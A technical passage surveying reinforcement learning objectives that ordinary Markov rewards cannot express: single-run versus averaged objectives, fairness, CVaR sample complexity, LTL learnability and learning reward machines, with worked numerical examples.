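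They also show that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. A simple case shows why. An agent with $n$ steps in an environment with $n$ states and deterministic moves can achieve the maximum entropy exactly when some path visits every state once. Deciding whether such a path exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

The same gap appears in imitation. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that had to match an expert who spends one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The agent was trained to match these shares within a single run, and over 12 steps it did so every time. An agent that chose its state independently at each step, with the right probabilities, would match them exactly in only 24% of runs.

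Optimising for infinitely many runs loses less as the actual number of runs grows. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* bounds this loss by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ runs, but the bound is loose. With three states, ten steps, 95% confidence and an objective that changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the visit shares, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 16,000 runs. The bound also excludes entropy, because it requires an objective with a bounded slope.

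### Memory across episodes

The original two-room agent stays in one room per episode. The table shows how the expected entropy of its visits, pooled over $K$ episodes, changes as $K$ grows from one toward infinity.

| Episodes | Independent coin flips | Alternating rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

If episodes are independent, the objective passes the coin test only for $K = 1$. For two episodes, always choosing room 1 and always choosing room 2 both score 0, but tossing a coin each time scores 0.5, so memory within an episode cannot recover the ordering. If the agent can remember earlier episodes, the designer can treat all $K$ episodes as one long run, which makes the pooled entropy a function of that run's trajectory. One bit that records the last room is enough to follow the alternating policy.

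Longer episodes do not always close the gap between one run and many. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) use a three-state example to disprove Mutti and colleagues' suggestion that the gap fades in infinite-horizon problems. The agent leaves the first state after one step and stays in one of the other two forever. The objective is to minimise the sum of the squared shares of visits to each state, which is lowest when visits are spread evenly.

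With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state receives 10% of the discounted visits. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the other two each receive 45% on average, which gives a score of 0.415. But in each run one of them receives 90% and the other nothing, so the expected score of a single run is 0.82.

Santos and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this gap for strongly convex objectives, meaning those that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount $c$ in every direction. Over $K$ independent runs, it is at least

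$$\frac{c}{2K}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\hat d(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\hat d(s,a)$ is the discounted share of one run that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. For squared shares the bound is exact, so the gap of 0.405 falls to about 0.04 over ten runs.

For long-run averages, the gap disappears if a memoryless policy keeps returning to the same set of states in every run, because the long-run share of time spent in each state is then the same in every run, with probability 1. The gap remains if an early random event determines which states the agent visits for the rest of the run.

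*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) introduced the first method for the discounted single-run problem. The method converts the problem into an equivalent MDP and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the agent's current position instead of solving the whole problem in advance. It outperformed the baselines in the paper's experiments.

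### Fairness on average and fairness in each run

The order of averaging matters in the same way when a designer wants to treat people fairly. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) considers a controller that twice allocates a task between two people. Each time, it can give the task to one person, at a cost of 10 to that person, or split it, at a cost of 8 to each. The designer wants to keep the largest individual cost low. In the table, "random order" means that one coin toss decides who takes the first task, and the other person takes the second.

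| Cost that the designer minimises | Always split | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Random order | Can memory recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected cost at each stage, summed | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Expected largest cost at each stage, summed | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes, none needed |
| Largest expected total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Expected largest total | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 | Yes |

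For the last objective, Hall and colleagues add each person's accumulated cost to the state, so the controller can compensate whoever has done worse so far. They tested the four criteria in a simulation of 13 buses serving a city and a suburb for a week. The two criteria based on expected outcomes came close to equal treatment in a typical week but left a large gap when demand in the city was high every day. The criterion based on accumulated outcomes kept the gap small in both cases.

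Standard dynamic programming fails for the first row because a stage's score depends on what the controller would do in every state it might be in. Hall and colleagues point out that backward induction still works if the planner chooses the actions for all those states together.

### Making the state a distribution

A planner can apply the same idea to entropy by replacing the agent's state with a probability distribution over states. Let $\mu_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in $s$ at step $t$. If the agent uses action probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s)$, then

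$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

In this new problem, the state is $\mu_t$, and an action $\pi_t$ gives a distribution over the original actions for each original state. The transitions are deterministic, and a Markov reward can be any function of $\mu_t$. For the entropy of the average visits over $T$ steps, the state also includes the sum of the distributions so far. The reward at the last step is the entropy of the average, which is this sum divided by $T$.

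The return now equals the objective for every policy that depends on the time and the original state, so this reward ranks those policies exactly as the objective does. This doesn't contradict the linearity theorem, because $\mu_t$ describes all the runs that the policy could produce and doesn't record what happened in any one of them. In the two rooms, an agent that tossed heads and one that tossed tails are in different places but have the same $\mu_t = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A belief state is also a distribution over states, but the agent updates it from its observations during a run.

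Planning over a distribution-valued state is hard because the state is continuous, with one dimension fewer than the number of original states. For ten states, a grid that records each probability to the nearest 1% has about $4 \times 10^{12}$ points. With four actions, the planner must also choose 30 independent numbers at every step. If the objective is concave in the occupancy measure, a convex program with one variable per state–action pair (40 in the discounted case) finds the optimum directly. The distribution-valued state is therefore mainly useful for objectives without this structure.

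An agent cannot compute $\mu_t$ from its own experience alone. It must know the transition probabilities and its own policy, or observe many copies of itself. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) connects concave objectives to mean-field games, in which each member of a large population receives a reward that depends on the population's distribution. A fleet of a thousand robots could estimate $\mu_t$ by counting how many are in each place. Adding $\mu_t$ to the state gives the fleet an ordinary state and recovers the ordering, but for a single agent it is a planning method that falls outside state augmentation.

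### What a policy would do elsewhere

Even a distribution-valued state contains no information about what an agent would do in states it never visits. Suppose a warehouse robot always uses the same corridor, and the designer wants it to stop if it is ever in the loading bay. Policies that differ only in the bay produce identical runs, as in Abel and colleagues' example of an unreachable state, so neither memory nor $\mu_t$ can distinguish them. Subramani and colleagues prove that a function of the policy itself can distinguish such policies, but that no ordering based on expected returns can, however many reward functions it uses.

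This preference is reasonable if the designer's model of the environment might be wrong or the robot might later work somewhere else. To express it with a reward, the designer has to change the environment. For example, 1% of training runs could start in the loading bay, with a reward of 1 for stopping there. The policy that stops then scores 0.01 higher than one that doesn't, but only in the modified environment. The designer also has to be able to put the robot in the bay, at least in simulation, and the new reward changes how the policy's other behaviour counts.

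Dynamic programming can produce the right behaviour without this change. It computes an action for every state in the model, so with a reward for stopping in the bay, it finds the right action there even if the robot never reaches the bay. But the two policies still tie when ranked from the usual starting point, and an agent that learns only from its own runs would have no data about the bay.

### Bonuses on action probabilities

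Other objectives concern what the agent does in the states it visits, but depend on the probabilities of its actions as well as the actions themselves. A regularised objective has the form

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t\bigl(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \alpha\,\Omega(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\bigr)\right],$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on the action probabilities and $\alpha$ is its weight. If $\Omega$ is minus the entropy, the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably.

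Such a penalty can protect the agent against errors in the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) considers an adversary that can change each state's rewards by amounts drawn from a given set. The worst such change has the same effect as a penalty on the agent's action probabilities in that state. For example, if the vector of changes to two actions' rewards has length at most $\alpha$, an agent that always picks one action can lose $\alpha$, while one that picks evenly can lose only about $0.71\alpha$. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) applies the same duality between reward changes and penalties to concave functions of the occupancy measure, which include the entropy of average visits.

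An entropy bonus violates independence, so memory cannot recover the ordering. A designer can instead redefine an action. The new action is a vector of probabilities $p$, and the environment uses it to draw the original action. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,p) = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s') - \alpha\,\Omega(p),$$

which is Markov on the original states and needs no memory. It gives every memoryless policy exactly the value that the regularised objective does.

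The linearity theorem still holds, but trajectories now record the chosen probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin in advance and then picks one action with certainty now differs from one that picks the vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Both take each action half the time, but only the second receives the bonus. The designer therefore has to know the agent's probabilities, not just its actions.

There are now infinitely many actions, but for entropy the extra computation is small. With entropy measured in nats, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. This policy's value, including the entropy bonus, is 1.31, compared with 1 for always taking the better action and 1.19 for choosing evenly. The agent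 can compute this reward from its own run, so the method recovers the ordering in a practical sense, though it does this by changing the actions instead of adding memory.

The same method could be extended to treat an entire policy as one action. The agent would choose its policy at the start and receive a reward equal to the objective's value for that policy. This can express any numerical objective, including one about what the robot would do in the loading bay. But ten states and four actions give more than a million deterministic memoryless policies, and the agent would have to compare them as unrelated options. The reward would only restate the objective, without the step-by-step structure that makes dynamic programming possible.

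## What does a larger state cost?

Adding memory to the state means a planner must work through more cases and a learning agent may need more experience. One increase can be much larger than the other. Remembering a running total can multiply the computation by thousands while adding little to the data an agent needs. The automaton for the objective "eventually reach the goal" has only two states, but no finite amount of data guarantees a good policy in every environment.

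### Counting states

An environment with $|S|$ states and an automaton with $|Q|$ states form a product with $|S| \times |Q|$ states. For example, a warehouse with 1,000 positions and an automaton with six states give 6,000 product states, which is easy to handle.

The automaton itself can be much larger, because translating an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton can produce a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. Suppose a robot passes a series of boxes, each with a code of $n$ bits, and then a door that displays a code once. The door's code must match the code on one of the boxes. A formula of length proportional to $n$ can require that at some point the robot passes a box and, for every bit, the door later shows the same value. But a deterministic automaton reads the run in order, so until the door appears it must record the set of codes that have occurred.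 There are $2^n$ possible codes and therefore $2^{2^n}$ possible sets, which is 256 for three bits and about 4.3 billion for five.

Many of these automaton states may never occur. If the warehouse has only ten boxes, the robot can encounter at most 1,024 sets of codes, so a planner can save work by building only the states that are reachable in that environment.

When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine that Le and colleagues use records every product transition seen so far. Ten environment states, four actions and three automaton states give 1,200 conceivable transitions and about $10^{361}$ possible records. Storing one record takes only 1,200 bits, but no table can hold a value for every augmented state. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

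If the reward at each step is 0 or 1, an undiscounted running total can take 21 values after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, no two reward sequences have the same discounted sum, so the total can take $2^{20}$ values, or about a million.

### Exact totals and rounded totals

Even without discounting, an algorithm that works through every total takes time exponential in the number of digits in the costs, as it does for variance. For example, a cost limit of 1,000,000 has seven digits but allows 1,000,001 whole-number totals.

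*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies how far this is avoidable when costs are never negative. Deciding whether some policy reaches a goal within a cost limit, with at least a given probability, is PSPACE-hard. That makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial memory, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. It can always be solved in exponential time, whereas no general algorithm is known when costs can have either sign. If the condition combines several cost limits with "and", "or" and "not", the problem is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The paper leaves open whether a single limit is equally hard. The problem is already hard for a Markov chain, which has no actions to choose.

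Planners often round the total instead. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, consider returns between 0 and 1 and round each reward up to a multiple of $\eta$. Over $H$ steps, the rounded return exceeds the true one by at most $H\eta$. They conclude that the policy's CVaR is within $H\eta/\tau$ of the optimum, but the factor $1/\tau$ is unnecessary, because if no return falls by more than $H\eta$, neither can the average of the worst returns.

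With ten steps and $\eta = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.01 at every risk level. A grid ten times finer lowers this bound to 0.001 but takes about 100 times as much computation, because the algorithm combines every total with every possible reward.

### Learning about every memory value at once

A larger state need not require more data. The memory doesn't affect how the environment behaves, and the designer knows the rule that updates it. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it can work out how the same transition would have updated any other memory value.

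For reward machines, this technique is called *counterfactual experience*. After each real transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes the next machine state $u'$ and the reward for every machine state $u$, and learns from each resulting transition from $(s, u)$ to $(s', u')$. For example, if a robot serves coffee that nobody has requested, it gets no reward, but the robot also learns from the same move that it would have earned one if someone had asked.

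Suppose an agent needs 100 observations of each action in each state. With ten states, four actions and 50 memory values, it would need 200,000 observations if it learned about every augmented state separately, but only 4,000 if it shared each observation across all the memory values. Sharing doesn't reduce computation, because the agent still has to make 50 updates after each step.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues used this idea in their 2018 work on reward machines. Their algorithm learns separate values for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. They proved that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy when a table stores the values. In a continuous environment, a neural-network version found better policies faster than hierarchical methods, which learn sub-tasks separately. Ávila Pires and colleagues applied the same idea to running totals when they edited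 their recorded games of Pong.

Counterfactual experience requires an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not choose, because the agent might have acted differently with another memory value. It also covers only places the agent has visited. If a robot enters the storeroom only after someone asks for coffee, it can't learn how to act there until someone asks.

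### How much data does CVaR need?

Wang and colleagues measure the loss during learning by *regret*, which adds up, over $K$ episodes, how far the CVaR of the agent's policy falls below the best possible CVaR. The agent knows the reward distributions but not the transition probabilities.

Before each episode, their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past data and plans over the original state and the running total. To encourage exploration, it subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall of actions the agent has rarely tried. In the simplest version, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. The bonus doesn't depend on the running total because the rule for updating it is already known, so the agent doesn't need to explore different totals.

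With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of their best version is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{SAK},$$

ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with $K$. The bound contains the number of original states, however many values the running total can take. At $\tau = 1$, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, it matches the best possible rate for expected return.

They also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least about $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$ on some problem, because small differences in probability become important when $\tau$ is low. Suppose one option fails 5% of the time and another 4.5%, where failure returns 0 and success returns 1. At $\tau = 0.05$, the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second a CVaR of 0.1, but an agent needs on the order of 2,000 trials to tell them apart.

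The two bounds differ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. For ten states and four actions, the table converts them into the number of episodes needed to reduce the average loss per episode to 0.1.

| Risk level $\tau$ | Rate of the lower bound | Rate of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 400,000 | 40 million |

Wang and colleagues close the gap if the returns of every policy have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some positive number. It is an open question whether this assumption is necessary. The algorithm needs much more computation than one would expect from these figures, because it replans before every episode. With a grid fine enough to keep the rounding error small, its running time grows as $K^2$.

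A bound that contains the number of states is of little use when states are camera images. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, replace this number with a dimension $d$. They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \psi(s')^\top \phi(s,a),$$

where $\psi$ and $\phi$ are unknown vectors with $d$ components, which the algorithm learns from data. It finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best CVaR after about

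$$\frac{H^7A^2d^4}{\tau^2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of states can be infinite. But with ten steps, four actions, five dimensions and $\tau = \varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $10^{15}$ episodes, so it mainly shows which quantities matter.

### When people supply the rewards

These methods assume that the agent sees its rewards and can update its total exactly. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that is told only whether each episode was better than a fixed reference run. A person gives these answers, and an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of them over $K$ episodes. The agent updates its total using rewards estimated from the answers, so the total may be wrong.

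Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features of a run, where one false answer could distort the estimate most. If the transition probabilities are known, its regret is at most about

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\tau}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\tau},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $\kappa$ measures how strongly a difference in reward affects people's answers.

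The first term is the regret from learning with honest answers, and the second is the regret from false ones. Lowering the risk level $\tau$ from 1 to 0.01 makes the first term ten times as large and the second 100 times as large. CVaR can give a bad run up to $1/\tau$ times its usual weight, so errors about bad runs matter most. If the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, the regret grows by about $\frac{H}{\tau}(SA + S\sqrt{AK})$.

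Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 false answers and $\tau = 0.2$. Under four kinds of attack, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. When the transitions were unknown, the ranges were 3,558 to 3,630 and 5,943 to 6,026. A method that ignored the possibility of false answers sometimes had lower regret than either version, but its confidence sets often failed to contain the true reward when there were many false answers.

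The theory assumes that the agent can solve its planning problem exactly, and the test problem was small enough to solve by enumeration. The results therefore give little evidence about how much computation larger problems would need.

### Sparse rewards

Even when there is enough data in principle, training can fail because the reward arrives too late. In Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR, the agent minimises its final shortfall below a target and gets no reward along the way. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that this is a particular problem when a discounted run never ends. If value iteration starts with every value at zero, they all stay at zero and every action looks equally good. The method works only if the starting values already reflect the shortfall.

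Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. If $c$ is the running total, which starts at minus the target, the reward is

$$\tilde r = \max(-c, 0) - \max(-(c + r), 0).$$

The two-step gamble with a target of 3 shows the difference. The table gives the rewards without discounting.

| Payments | Final shortfall | Rewards if only the end counts | Redistributed rewards |
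|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | 2 | 0, −2 | 0, 1 |
| 0, then 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 2, then 0 | 1 | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

In every row, the redistributed rewards add up to 3 more than the others, so the ranking of policies for a given target doesn't change.

The formula is the case $f(x) = \min(x, 0)$ of the equivalent reward that Ávila Pires and colleagues derived for expected utilities. The main advance is in the algorithms built on the formula. Muni and colleagues prove that value iteration now converges from any bounded starting values, and they give a version of Q-learning that needs no model of the environment.

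They tested both algorithms on a robot crossing a four-by-five grid with craters. Each step gave a reward of −1, or −10 in a crater, and a quarter of the robot's moves went in an unintended direction. At low values of $\tau$, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than a policy that maximised the expected return, and the robot entered fewer craters. Q-learning closely matched value iteration except when $\tau$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy changes to a longer but safer route.

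These experiments show that the algorithms find cautious policies, but not how much the redistributed rewards speed up learning, because the only outside baseline was the policy that ignores risk.

The experiments used about 5,000 values of the total, spaced 0.044 apart. For this grid and a discount factor of 0.9, the theory guarantees a CVaR within about $0.4/\tau$ of the optimum. That is 0.4 at $\tau = 1$ but 40 at $\tau = 0.01$, which is 40% of the range of possible returns (−100 to 0). When rewards are never positive, a designer can get a more useful estimate by solving the problem twice, rounding totals down to get a lower bound on the best CVaR and up to get an upper bound. In the experiments, the two bounds moved closer together as the grid became finer.

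### Rare totals and sudden jumps

An agent may seldom see some memory values during training. If a heavy early loss occurs in one run out of 1,000, an agent that learns only from the totals it actually reaches gets little practice at recovering from that loss. The Q-learning algorithm of Muni and colleagues instead updates every total on the grid after each real step, which takes about 5,000 updates. It converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every original state, even if some totals never occur. An agent with a neural network can train on a random selection of totals instead of all of them.

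Replacing totals doesn't help if the rare event also changes the environment. A robot that has lost a wheel moves differently, so it can't use data from an intact robot to learn how to recover, no matter what total the designer attaches to that data.

Discontinuous objectives are harder to learn. Suppose a robot needs a return of at least 100 and earns 1 per step. If the objective is to reduce the shortfall, redistribution gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step. If the objective is the probability of reaching 100, the redistributed reward is 0 for the first 99 steps and 1 for the 100th, so the signal is as sparse as it was before redistribution.

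Rounding can also cause much larger errors. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 in each of ten steps and needs a total of 1 to succeed. If the planner rounds each reward down to a multiple of 0.03, it computes a total of 0.9. The return is off by only 0.1, but the estimated probability of success falls from 1 to 0.

An objective's value can also jump when the probabilities of outcomes change slightly. Wang and colleagues give the example of estimating the median of a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 1. With an odd number of tosses, the sample median is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however large the sample. CVaR is easier to estimate because it changes gradually with the probabilities.

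### Why temporal objectives have no general guarantee

For many LTL objectives, a designer cannot calculate in advance an upper limit on the amount of data needed. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask which formulas are PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). To meet this standard, an algorithm must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

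In their main example, a robot stands in a hall with two buttons and must eventually reach a goal. Each press of one button opens the way to the goal with probability $p$, and each press of the other drops the robot into an inescapable pit with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which.

Pressing the right button forever is certain to succeed, and pressing the wrong one is certain to fail. Alternating between them succeeds only about half the time. Until the robot has seen one of the buttons work, it has no evidence about which to choose. The probability that nothing has happened after $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, and in that case any guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible environments. To keep the chance of a bad policy below $\delta$, the robot therefore needs at least

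$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is 1,609 presses if $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. A simulator that lets the agent test any action in any state doesn't help either.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that a fixed number of steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. For every other formula, some behaviour either satisfies it if repeated forever but can still end in failure after any number of repetitions, or violates it if repeated forever but can still end in success after any number of repetitions. They turn the same pair of environments into a counterexample for each such formula by choosing which facts are true in the hall, at the goal and in the pit.

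Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability objectives. Their proof relies on the sensitivity to small model errors described earlier.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives. They varied $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 in the two-button problem and measured how often each algorithm found a nearly optimal policy. With enough samples the algorithms succeeded, but the number they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

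### Deadlines and other ways round the problem

A deadline makes the objective finitary. If the robot must reach the goal within 1,000 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about 0.1% of the time. The robot still can't learn which button is right from a small sample, but the choice now makes almost no difference to its chance of success. To learn a finitary formula, Yang and colleagues add memory to the state and convert the formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps. PAC algorithms already exist for such rewards.

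But the deadline has to suit the task. If reaching the goal usually takes a million steps, a deadline of 1,000 steps makes the objective easy to learn but nearly useless.

Yang and colleagues describe three other approaches:

- The designer can supply information about the environment. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, for instance, the agent can calculate how many samples it needs.
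- The algorithm can report how good its policy is guaranteed to be, given the data so far. In the worst case, the guarantee is only that the probability of success is at least 0.
- The designer can replace the formula with an approximation that depends on a parameter such as a discount factor.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) places many popular methods under the third approach. The best policies under these methods become optimal for the original formula only as the parameter approaches a limit it can never reach.

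### Learning in the limit

An algorithm can still be certain to find an optimal policy eventually. Le and colleagues prove this for every omega-regular objective, including every LTL formula, by first translating the objective into an average reward. They then solve a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards uses

$$\gamma_k = 1 - \frac1k, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac1k, \qquad \delta_k = \frac1{k^2}.$$

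The discount factor approaches 1, while the permitted error and the chance of failure shrink. The expected number of failed rounds is at most $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \cdots \approx 1.64$, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

In the remaining rounds, a policy whose average reward is $g$ below the optimum has a discounted loss of roughly $g/(1-\gamma_k) = gk$. This loss grows with $k$ while the permitted error falls, so it eventually exceeds the permitted error. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies on the augmented state, so if the algorithm returns policies of this kind, every policy it returns from some round onwards is optimal.

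But the agent can't tell when it has reached that round. In the hall with two buttons, it may have a wrong policy after a million presses and no evidence that the policy is wrong. To decide when to stop training, a designer therefore still needs a deadline, a lower limit on the transition probabilities or some other knowledge of the environment.

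## Can the needed memory be learned from data?

In most of the examples so far, the designer knew what the agent had to remember, but often nobody does. A restaurant owner can tell good service from bad without being able to list the past events that make the difference. The designer may still have data, such as records of events and rewards, demonstrations by someone who does the task well, or scores for whole runs. A learning algorithm then has to work out from these which histories the agent needs to tell apart.

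### When two histories are equivalent

Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. The smallest memory that reproduces the rewards exactly has one state for each group of equivalent histories. This is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory.

A memory with fewer values than there are groups of equivalent histories would have to hold the same value after two histories that are not equivalent. Some continuation earns different rewards after those two histories, but a reward based on the memory would be the same. One value per group is enough, because two equivalent histories are still equivalent after the same next event. The coffee task has two groups, depending on whether the robot owes someone a coffee. In the borrowed-tools task, each number of tools has its own group, so no finite memory works.

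A learning algorithm sees only some histories and some continuations. Suppose a robot has three records of coffee requests and servings.

| Events | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Serve, serve | 0, 0 |
| Request, serve, serve | 0, 1, 0 |
| Request, request | 0, 0 |

A reward machine with one state gives every serving the same reward, which contradicts the second record. Two states are enough. The first request must lead to a new state, "coffee owed", because a serving earns 1 there and 0 at the start. The serving must then lead back to the starting state.

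The records don't determine one transition. A second request could leave the machine in "coffee owed" or return it to the start, as if cancelling the first. Both machines fit all the data, and only a run with two requests followed by a serving can show which is right. If the robot adopts the machine in which requests cancel, it has no reason to serve a guest who has asked twice, so it won't discover its mistake unless it explores.

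A plain-English task description, like those *RM-VLM* uses, can settle such a question without more data. For example, "serve anyone who has asked" implies that a second request does not cancel the first.

### Asking questions about rewards

Dana Angluin's 1987 $L^*$ algorithm learns an automaton from a teacher who answers whether a particular sequence of events earns the reward and whether the current automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which the algorithm uses to find a continuation that separates two histories it had treated as equivalent. The number of questions grows polynomially with the size of the smallest correct automaton.

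In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, the agent learns an automaton that predicts rewards from the history, and it answers the learning algorithm's questions by acting in the environment. To find out whether a sequence earns a reward, it tries to produce the sequence and sees whether a reward follows. To check whether the automaton is correct, it explores until a reward contradicts it. With probability 1, the agent eventually finds an optimal policy if the rewards are deterministic, a finite automaton can compute them from the history, the agent keeps trying every action, and the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges.

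The paper compares $L^*$ with EDSM, which makes no queries. EDSM arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges branches as long as no record contradicts the result. $L^*$ did much better in a simple task where the agent had to choose one option four times in a row and then another. Two other tasks used a five-by-five grid where moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. In one, the robot earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. $L^*$ made little progress on this task, but EDSM found a good policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent that had the correct automaton from the start. In the other, the reward depended on the robot's previous two actions, and $L^*$ succeeded while EDSM got stuck.

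Randomness makes the agent an unreliable teacher because it can fail to complete the sequence it is testing. A sequence that requires ten successful moves is completed in only about 0.6% of attempts. After a fixed number of failures, the program recorded the sequence as unrewarded, even though completing it might have earned a reward. The convergence proof, however, assumes that the agent keeps trying.

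### Learning the machine and the policy together

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent's mistakes decide when to revise the machine. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agent learns a policy using its current reward machine.
2. If the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's predictions, the agent stores the episode.
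3. The algorithm finds the smallest machine that fits every stored episode.

The machine has to be small because one with a separate branch for every stored episode would always fit the data but predict nothing about new episodes. Deciding whether any machine of a given size fits is NP-complete. A logic solver can look for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, but this is too slow for large problems. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster merging method, but the agent is then no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

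That guarantee also requires episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1)-1$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $|U|$ is the number of machine states. For ten environment states and four machine states, the minimum is 10,239 steps. The experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps, and the policies still converged to the optimum.

| Task | Joint inference | Comparison methods |
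|---|---|---|
| Driving by right-of-way rules | Optimal within 100,000 steps | Near zero after 2 million |
| Office errands | Optimal within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum after 200,000 |
| Crafting tools, as in Minecraft | Optimal within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum after 600,000 |

One comparison method also added memory to the state, with one bit per label to record whether that label had ever occurred. These bits can't record the order of events or whether the car has stopped exactly once at the current junction, so part of the difference comes from that method's poor choice of memory. All the methods received correct labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) extends the approach to uncertain labels.

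In the driving task, the learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of labels that could occur on that map, so more data from the same map could not have distinguished them. On a new map that allows other sequences, the two machines might give different rewards.

### When the smallest machine remembers nothing

A reward machine can predict every reward and still be useless as a memory if the agent can't see the whole environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms and a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in.

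A machine with one state predicts the rewards perfectly, because eating a cookie always earns 1. But the agent also needs to remember where the cookie might be. Three states are enough for an optimal policy, in which the agent presses the button, checks the blue room and, if that is empty, goes to the green room. Predicting what the agent will see takes four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room and cookie in the blue room.

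Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore search for a machine that predicts observations. They call a machine *perfect* if its state and the current observation contain everything from the past that helps predict the next observation and reward. An optimal policy that uses a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. Such a machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states.

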